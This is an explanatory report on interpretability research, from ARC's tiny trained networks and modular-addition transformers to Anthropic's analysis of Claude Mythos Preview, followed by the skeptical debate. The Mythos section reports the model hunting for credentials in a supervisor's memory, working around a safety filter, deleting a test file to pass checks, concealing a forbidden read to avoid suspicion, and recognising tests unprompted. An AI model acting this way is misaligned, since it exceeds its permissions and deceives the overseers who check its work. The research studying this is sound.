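hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

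outputs = W_oh hₙ

W_hi contains the d weights from the new number to the neurons, and W_hh contains the d² weights from the neurons' previous activations to their next ones. After the last of the n numbers, W_oh turns the hidden state into one output per position, and the position with the highest output is the answer. With d = 16 neurons and n = 10 numbers, the network has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 parameters.

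The smallest network has two neurons and takes two numbers as input. ARC also built a version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. If the neurons' activations are a and b when a new number x arrives, the next activations are ReLU(x − a + b) and ReLU(−x + a − b). At the end, the two outputs are a − b and b − a.

For the input (3, 1), the hidden state starts at (0, 0) and becomes (3, 0) after the first number. After the second number, the activations are ReLU(1 − 3 + 0) = 0 and ReLU(−1 + 3 − 0) = 2, so the hidden state is (0, 2). The outputs are −2 and 2, and since the second output is higher, the network picks the second position, which holds the 1.

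The same thing happens with any two different numbers. The first neuron ends with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't, and the second neuron ends with the reverse. Each neuron has a clear meaning, and the network is always right.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC considers a network explained when someone can work out from its weights how well it performs, and calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Such an estimate can be very crude, such as guessing before any analysis that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10% of the time.

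One test compares the mechanistic estimate with random sampling. Running a network with an accuracy of 95.3% on 10,000 random inputs typically measures that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To pass, the mechanistic estimate must be at least as close on average for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks. ARC conjectures that some method can always pass this test, given suitable advice about the network, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

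The other test, surprise accounting, is harder. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines it as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour remains given the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where a yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to go the other way counts as one bit.

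ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, that is 256 coincidences, or 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, takes one bit and lowers the total to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes 23 bits, including the one for the OR gate, and leaves nothing to explain because a statement or its negation is always true.

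ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. The bits needed to store the weights set an upper limit on that number, but nobody can measure it exactly. Deciding whether a network is fully understood therefore takes some judgement, even for tiny networks.

### Ten parameters and 32 parameters

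| Neurons | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% | Understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, using 22 neurons | Not understood |

To explain the trained ten-parameter network, ARC looked at the difference between its two outputs. If x₀ and x₁ are the inputs, the difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that depend on which neurons are active. The patterns of active neurons divide the plane of possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, the larger coefficient is always the one that gives the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal for the network to be right everywhere, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when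 the two inputs are almost the same. The error rate calculated from the weights is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The explanation comes to about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of ten parameters and whether each of four weights was larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four regions added four more. The two near-equalities add 11 bits each, because two numbers would agree to one part in 2,048 by chance about once in 2,048 tries. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

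Checking every region becomes impractical in larger networks. The 432-parameter network applies ReLU 160 times while processing ten numbers, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, although many may never occur. Its weights take up fewer than 14,000 bits at 32 bits each, so a list of regions could be far longer than the network it is supposed to explain.

The 32-parameter network was already too complicated for ARC to accept a purely region-by-region explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of checks, and made two accuracy estimates that need different amounts of computation. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but is less sure that it fully understood the network.

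### A running maximum in two neurons

In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with only a few strong connections. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost no input from the other 14. At each step, neuron 2's activation becomes the sum of the two neurons' previous activations, and neuron 4's becomes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose the sequence begins 2, 5, 3. After the 2, the activations of neurons 2 and 4 are 0 and 2. After the 5, they are 2 and 3, and after the 3, they are 5 and 0. Their sums are 2, 5 and 5, which is the largest number so far at each step. Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeded it.

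Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the running maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 holds a similar gap, but for a maximum that leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1's maximum leaves out the number before that. Together, such "leave-one-out" maximums show where the largest number is and how large the runner-up is. In the sequence 2, 5, 3, leaving out the 2 or the 3 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out the 5 gives 3.

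ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't simply be a copy of it. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons have many strong connections, so ARC could not isolate them as it had the first five. The descriptions of those five are also approximations, and the errors matter more in neurons that build on other neurons.

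ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, and says that matching random sampling would be "a major research breakthrough". Sampling is hard to beat here because each run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. A laptop can do 10,000 runs in a fraction of a second.

The five neurons are good examples of understandable units, although "the amount by which the latest number beat the record" is not a familiar concept like "dog head". ARC can describe them with formulas, which nobody has done for the dog-head neuron. But these formulas are not enough to explain how a network of only 16 neurons gets its answers.

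### Attempts by other researchers

ARC invited others to try, and two readers posted partial results in the forum discussion of *AlgZoo*. One studied the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step. A formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and on how long ago the largest one appeared, accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these signals. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

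Martin Keane made more progress in explaining the output. He found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and that the output weights convert the angle on this spiral into a position. An adjustment about a quarter as large distinguishes sequences where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does. Ablating almost any neuron severely reduced the accuracy, so no small circuit produced the output on its own.

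Keane simplified the problem by setting every input except the largest two to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. This made the mechanism easier to see, but it also suggests that its mistakes come from the other eight numbers. An explanation of how the network handles two numbers therefore can't predict an accuracy of 95.3%.

Another commenter asked Keane to turn his account into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once these are fixed, the network's calculation is linear and much easier to analyse. But he needed a separate linear description for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. He wrote that he was not sure he had done what was asked, and he did not give an accuracy estimate.

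ARC has since had more success with untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method for estimating the average output of networks with random weights. Its estimates were significantly better than sampling when the layers were wide. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. It does not yet solve the AlgZoo problem, because training gives weights a structure that random weights lack. ARC says its methods must handle trained networks to be of practical use.

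### A larger network that adds on a circle

A much larger network has a more complete explanation. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters, more than 500 times as many as ARC's network. The transformer learned modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. Hours on a clock add in a similar way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

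On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 and 3 are 300 and 90 degrees. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network similarly represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It combines the angles with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

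sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore adds the scores for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, while the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4.

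Nanda and colleagues found that a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 MLP neurons. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. So most neurons have a clear role, but that role is to represent a wave of a particular frequency, which dozens of other neurons also represent. This supports the view that networks can be understood more than it supports the claim that neurons stand for familiar concepts.

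The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand how the network learned. The network memorised its training examples early on, but didn't solve new problems correctly until about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies during training, they showed that the trigonometric method had been developing gradually since well before this sudden improvement.

The task makes this network easier to explain than ARC's. Every number plays the same role on the circle, so one formula covers all cases. The network is also almost perfectly accurate, so an ideal algorithm predicts its performance, whereas an explanation of ARC's network must also account for its mistakes. Finally, it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check an explanation on all of them, which they can't do for ARC's network because it accepts any sequence of ten real numbers.

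### Clocks, pizzas and an unopened layer

Nanda and colleagues said that they could "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but later researchers have disputed how general and complete their account is. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and found that similar networks can learn a different one, which they called the pizza. In the pizza, the network averages the two numbers' points on a circle instead of adding their angles, and works out the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

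The pizza method can't distinguish between the sums of different pairs of numbers when the numbers in each pair are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, even though the sums are different. Zhong and colleagues saw the expected failures when they restricted a pizza network to one circle, which reduced its accuracy to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

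Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, raised a more basic objection. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons in pizza networks approximate an integral, in much the same way as one can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. For each frequency, with k now standing for the angle per unit, the identity is

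∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle.

They then used this account to calculate, from the weights alone, an upper limit on the approximation's error that holds for every input. The limit was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues say the limit is so much higher because they don't completely understand how the rectangles' errors cancel out.

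They also found that the pizza account was incomplete. In a network that was supposed to use the pizza method, the pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula for 98%. The neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which corrects the errors for opposite numbers. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such extra circles but thought they didn't significantly affect the predictions.

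Researchers disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that they are different implementations of the same general algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in all the sets. This resembles a classical theorem about remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10.

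These disputes have refined the original explanation more than overturned it, since everyone involved still describes the network in terms of waves and circles. But they show that an explanation can pass ablation tests and still leave out how a whole layer works.

### Whether the standard is too strict

One could object that failing ARC's tests does not make a network incomprehensible in the ordinary sense. The tests require something like calculating from an engine's blueprints how often it will stall, and a mechanic can understand the engine without being able to do that. ARC partly accepts this objection, saying that the field is not close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks "in the sense we discuss", and that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

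Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a stricter standard than ARC's. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, even one that has nothing to do with the task. ARC considers proof unrealistic for large networks and accepts a best guess instead. For the same transformer, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

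In another respect, ARC's sampling test is too lenient. A computer could pass it with a long calculation that no person can follow, and ARC is looking for methods that run automatically. Its estimates for random networks pass the test even though those networks have learned nothing. The test therefore measures whether a method can predict a network's behaviour from its weights, which is related to human understanding but not the same.

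An informal standard has problems too, because people may disagree about whether an explanation meets it. In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged researchers to find the rule used to label a small transformer's training data and to explain how the network worked. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a solution by Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who explained the mechanism but did not find the rule, and argued that the network had never learned it. Casper marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk.

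The 432-parameter network has no full explanation even by an informal standard. Nobody has explained what most of its neurons contribute or traced the runner-up's position from the input weights to the output. The objection would be stronger if researchers had a complete description of the network and lacked only the estimate.

The result supports the claim that nobody has yet fully understood a large network, since researchers cannot fully understand even this small one. It is much weaker evidence that nobody ever could, because few people have tried and they have made progress. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, takes a similar view of the largest models. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls the language model GPT-5.6 a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic", but thinks an explanation very likely exists. He is less confident that anyone can find it efficiently, and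 gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

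## What Anthropic could read inside Claude Mythos Preview

The networks that researchers have explained most completely are small and perform artificial tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, was Anthropic's most capable model when the company announced it in April 2026. Anthropic let only selected partners use it, for defensive cybersecurity, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a section on what researchers could read from the model's activations. They mainly wanted to know what the model represented internally when it behaved badly, and whether it represented being in a test. They did not try to explain the whole model. Most of this work used earlier versions of the model, which behaved badly more often.

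None of the main methods matches concepts with single neurons. The table also includes the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers described later in 2026 and applied to other Claude models.

| Method | Unit | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One direction | Researchers choose the concept in advance |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many learned directions | People or language models label them afterwards |
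| Activation verbaliser | A written description | A second model writes it |
| Jacobian lens | One direction per token | The model's own vocabulary |

### Features active during a search for credentials

Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and looked at which features were active in recorded sessions. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that it had signed changes before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

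A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected running programs, and its activation rose during the memory scan. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model suggested tools for copying the supervising program's memory. Features for persisting after failure and for switching to a fallback method were also active. The researchers could therefore tell that the model represented its actions as risky as it took them, but they found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

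In a second session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model left the setting out and added a comment telling the user to supply it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the comment, although the text mentioned none of these. But the activation verbaliser, an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe activations in words, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as showing that the model was getting around a check, not that the model judged this to be wrong.

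Anthropic also used SAE features to search transcripts from the model's training. The researchers flagged a transcript if a feature for a concept such as deception or distress reached the top 1% of a comparison set. A "deception" feature can respond to a story about deception as well as to a deceptive act, so they used a language model to help discard cases in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

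One flagged transcript exposed a bug in the training setup. The task required the model to delete files, but the model had no tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active while it planned this.

### Raising and lowering the same feature

The model searched less for credentials both when Anthropic raised the activation of the feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" and when it lowered it. Going by the label, raising the activation should have made the model search more if the feature drives the search, and lowering it should have made the model more reckless if the feature works as a warning.

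When the researchers raised the activation enough, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. When they lowered it, the model tried to complete the task by ordinary means and did not consider inspecting the supervising program. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common, and refusal became the main response only at higher strengths.

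Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both a risky action and a negative view of it. A little more of the feature makes the action more likely to come up, while a lot more triggers refusal. A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that f is the feature's activation, and that the model's tendency to search for credentials is

f − 3 × ReLU(f − 2).

The first term is the pull towards the action, and the second is a refusal mechanism that starts when f exceeds 2. At f = 2, the tendency is 2. Lowering f to 0 reduces the tendency to 0 because the idea never comes up. Raising f to 4 also reduces it, to 4 − 6 = −2, because refusal outweighs the pull.

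The label was a reasonable summary of what activated the feature, but it wasn't enough to predict the effect of changing the feature, which depends on what later layers do with it. The effects of changing the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet were easier to predict. Raising it produced false error reports, and lowering it hid real errors.

As further evidence for the negative view, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions for emotions. The ten most similar were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so no single emotion direction accounts for even 2% of the feature's direction.

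Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so the researchers had trouble attributing changes in behaviour to changes in how active a feature was. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for phrases or commands that appeared in the bad behaviour.

### Emotions or situations

A linear probe is the simplest of the methods. Researchers record activation vectors h for two sets of examples that differ in one respect, and subtract the averages:

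d = average h with the concept − average h without it

The probe's reading for a new vector h is its dot product with this direction, d · h. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then their difference d is (2, 0), and the vector (2, 5) has a reading of 4. Researchers can also steer the model by adding or subtracting d. The label's accuracy depends on the examples, because d reflects every average difference between the two sets, including any unrelated to the label.

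Anthropic made directions for emotions in a similar way, using stories about characters who feel them. The researchers then cut off real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had it continue from there. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made it deliberate more and act destructively less often. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion directions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think.

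Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that these directions may stand in for representations of situations. Desperate people in stories are usually also running out of options, so a direction derived from such stories could represent either the emotion or the situation. This would explain why "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a trait, have the same effect, since both could belong to situations that call for care.

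Peiris also cites an episode in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" direction became more active during the failed attempts and less active when the model settled on a trivial approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions became more active as it presented a final proof, which was wrong. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong proof anomalous if the directions represent emotions, but this is a weak argument, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides a better argument. Steering that model towards desperation made it cheat on tasks more often, but its text showed no desperation.

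Peiris suggests testing this on sessions in which the model concealed something. In one of them, the model had been told not to read certain records, but a search that was too broad returned the answer to its task. The model submitted the answer and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports that no worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that it was an accident. Features for strategic manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were active later. Anthropic does not report readings for emotions. If these did not change during the concealment, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of behaviour.

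Both sides accept that steering along these directions changes what the model does. They disagree about what the directions represent, much as Räz asked whether an "aeroplane" neuron might instead detect shiny tubes. Peiris's test is as necessary for the situational account as for the emotional one, because "situation" is broad enough to fit almost any result after the fact.

### How often the model represented a test

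A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test. Anthropic therefore searched Mythos Preview's activations for signs that it represented its situation as a test, including when its text did not mention one. The researchers first removed test scenarios that contained explicit references to evaluation or monitoring.

The researchers built a linear probe from prompts that described the same situation with and without calling it a test. The probe's readings were noisy and only weakly matched the verbaliser's descriptions, so the system card's estimate comes from the verbaliser. They applied the verbaliser to the activations just before each of the model's replies and checked whether the description mentioned an evaluation.

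In 83.0% of the replies, neither the activations nor the text showed any sign that the model recognised a test. Another 7.6% showed clear signs, mostly only in the activations, and the remaining 9.4% were ambiguous. If the verbaliser was right, the model therefore recognised a test in between 7.6% and 17.0% of its replies. Of the conversations, 28.7% contained at least some recognition that the model did not express.

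A verbaliser might mention a test even when the model doesn't represent one, so Anthropic also tried it on ordinary coding sessions. It found signs of a test in only seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3%), so random false alarms are unlikely to explain the higher figure. But Anthropic points out that real situations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms than routine coding.

In an earlier version of the model, the researchers subtracted directions for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests. Subtracting unrelated directions had smaller or statistically insignificant effects. The representation of being tested therefore seems to affect behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how the model would behave if it had no idea it was being tested.

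Newer models show similar signs. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of test awareness that the model does not always express. It also reports that the model represents reckless actions as transgressive while performing them. By November there was a further version, Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the world's most powerful model.

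### Descriptions written by a second model

The verbaliser is a large network that nobody fully understands either, so its reliability depends on how it learned to write descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to read. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description z. The reconstructor, R, then tries to recover h from the description alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder, which is trained to minimise the average of

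‖h − R(z)‖².

Gradients cannot pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

If the error is 0.15 and the distance is 0.5, the score is 0.7. Their finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

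The descriptions can score well without being true, or even readable. They stay readable because both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries of text, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser from changing too much afterwards. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but are often wrong about details. For example, the verbaliser may name a king whom a passage about a royal dynasty doesn't mention. A claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

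Anthropic acknowledges in a plain-language account of the method that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly, only what follows from it. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

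The researchers also tested the descriptions by editing them. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyme, the verbaliser described a plan to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

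Such checks show that the descriptions contain real information about the activations, but it's still doubtful whether reading them counts as understanding the network. Researchers can use a verbaliser to learn what an activation represents without learning how the weights produced it or what later layers will do with it. Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Most of that gap remains even when every description is correct.

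A second model's description can still be good evidence about what a network represents if researchers confirm it in some other way, but an unconfirmed description is hard to interpret. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files, and it deleted a test file that its changes had broken. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, although the model's text never did. Anthropic found no SAE feature for grading, and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn one. But the instructions had mentioned a reward for making the tests pass, so a verbaliser that only guessed from the context might also have mentioned grading. Anthropic did not test whether a representation of grading affected what the model did.

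### Swapping a spider for an ant

The Jacobian lens produces words without a second model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers calculate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that shows how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

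J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at that layer and token t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream in the last layer at the same token or a later one. They average over many positions in 1,000 texts. The average matters because a single text can create accidental links. If a prompt tells the model to say "Paris" when a light is red, anything that represents red will make "Paris" more likely, but only in that prompt.

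Multiplying J(ℓ) by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers measure an activation vector along each direction, much as a linear probe does, and list the tokens with the highest values.

The researchers tested the lens on questions with an unstated intermediate step. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

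In 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Both swaps should work at the same depth if the "spider" direction already contains some of the "8" direction, so the model seems to use the animal to work out the number.

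The effect of a swap also depended on the task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" and asked the model for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, although only the first depended on that direction. As with the feature for unsafe code, the researchers could not tell from a correct label what the model would do with the information.

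Only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at any point, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they seem to have a disproportionate influence on reasoning. For 90 questions with an intermediate step, the researchers split the representation of the missing concept into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 28%, and in 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the word directions.

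The researchers conclude that language models have a small set of representations that they can report and reason with, and do much more processing that they cannot report or reason with. They compare this with the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They do not claim that Claude has the brain's architecture or take a position on whether it has experiences. A set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes Nanda's successful replication of some of the experiments on an open model.

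The lens can't show everything a model represents. In its basic form it has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

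## The argument that large networks have no short explanation

Anthropic's methods leave most of what happens inside Claude unexplained, and some researchers expect all large networks to remain mostly unexplained. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that nobody is likely to explain such a network step by step. They object to the attempt to build up an explanation from neurons and circuits, but do not claim that nothing inside a network can be understood.

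Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the premise that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. A complex system has a huge number of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and it behaves in ways that a few of the same parts would not. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often can't explain even their own decisions. A driver may be unable to say why he chose one parking space over the next, because many small influences combined to produce the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore doubt that anyone could set out a model's reasoning in full, and they add that it may not consist of steps people can grasp.

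Many weak influences would be hard to explain briefly. Suppose a model's preference for one answer is the sum of 10,000 contributions, 5,050 of them +0.01 and 4,950 of them −0.01. The total is 1, but no single contribution accounts for more than a hundredth of it, and a list of the ten largest would explain almost nothing.

Whether a real network's behaviour comes from countless weak influences seems to depend on the task. About 200 of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for verb agreement. But keeping verb agreement mostly intact took about 100,000 connections, and Shilov and colleagues could explain only about a tenth of ordinary prompts with small groups of neurons.

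Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists face a harder problem and seem undaunted. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that complex systems can't be explained at all. But biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood and still have no complete account of any animal, so the comparison gives more hope of explaining parts of a network than of explaining all of it.

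Hendrycks and Hiscott also draw an analogy with biology, where nobody tries to understand an organism by starting from subatomic particles. But biologists do study cells and molecules, and it isn't obvious whether a neuron in a network is more like a cell or an electron. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, suggests that networks may have several levels that researchers can study separately. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without examining the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain and heat. Small circuits that recall names might similarly be separate from the parts of a network that represent grammar or a chess position. Deception would be at one of the higher levels, where perhaps only a handful of behaviours are active for each token, so checking for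 it could take little work.

Vaintrob calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't predict that it will prove true. It is enough to answer the claim that interpretability cannot work, but it is not evidence that networks have such levels. He also agrees with the critics that a complete understanding down to the neuron is neither likely nor desirable.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, so the weights are at least a billion times as long. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably replace it with something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, somebody would have solved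 the problem long ago.

A short explanation also has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. Accidents often happen in such cases. For example, an explanation of a self-driving car that covers only ordinary pedestrians is of little use when someone crosses the road in a dinosaur costume.

This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a much longer explanation could still be useful. A thousand long books contain about a gigabyte of text, a thousandth of a terabyte. Nobody could remember them all, but a reader with a particular question could look up the right chapter. Length alone doesn't make something hard to understand. Nobody could shorten a telephone directory to a paragraph, because the numbers follow no rule, but people understand how a directory works. Some of a language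 model's size must likewise come from storing facts. The comparison is imperfect because a directory's contents are separate from the method of looking them up, while a network's weights may both store facts and retrieve them.

Hinton's remark is about how hard it is to invent the rules, but people may still be able to understand them once a network has learned them. Nobody programmed the network that learned modular addition to use sines and cosines, but researchers were able to understand its method.

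Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They take this to mean that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. The model without those layers is also a shorter description of most of the behaviour, though still far too long for a person to read. Gyges's argument that a fully optimised system has no explanation smaller than itself doesn't apply to these networks, because a network that works almost as well without a layer is not fully optimised.

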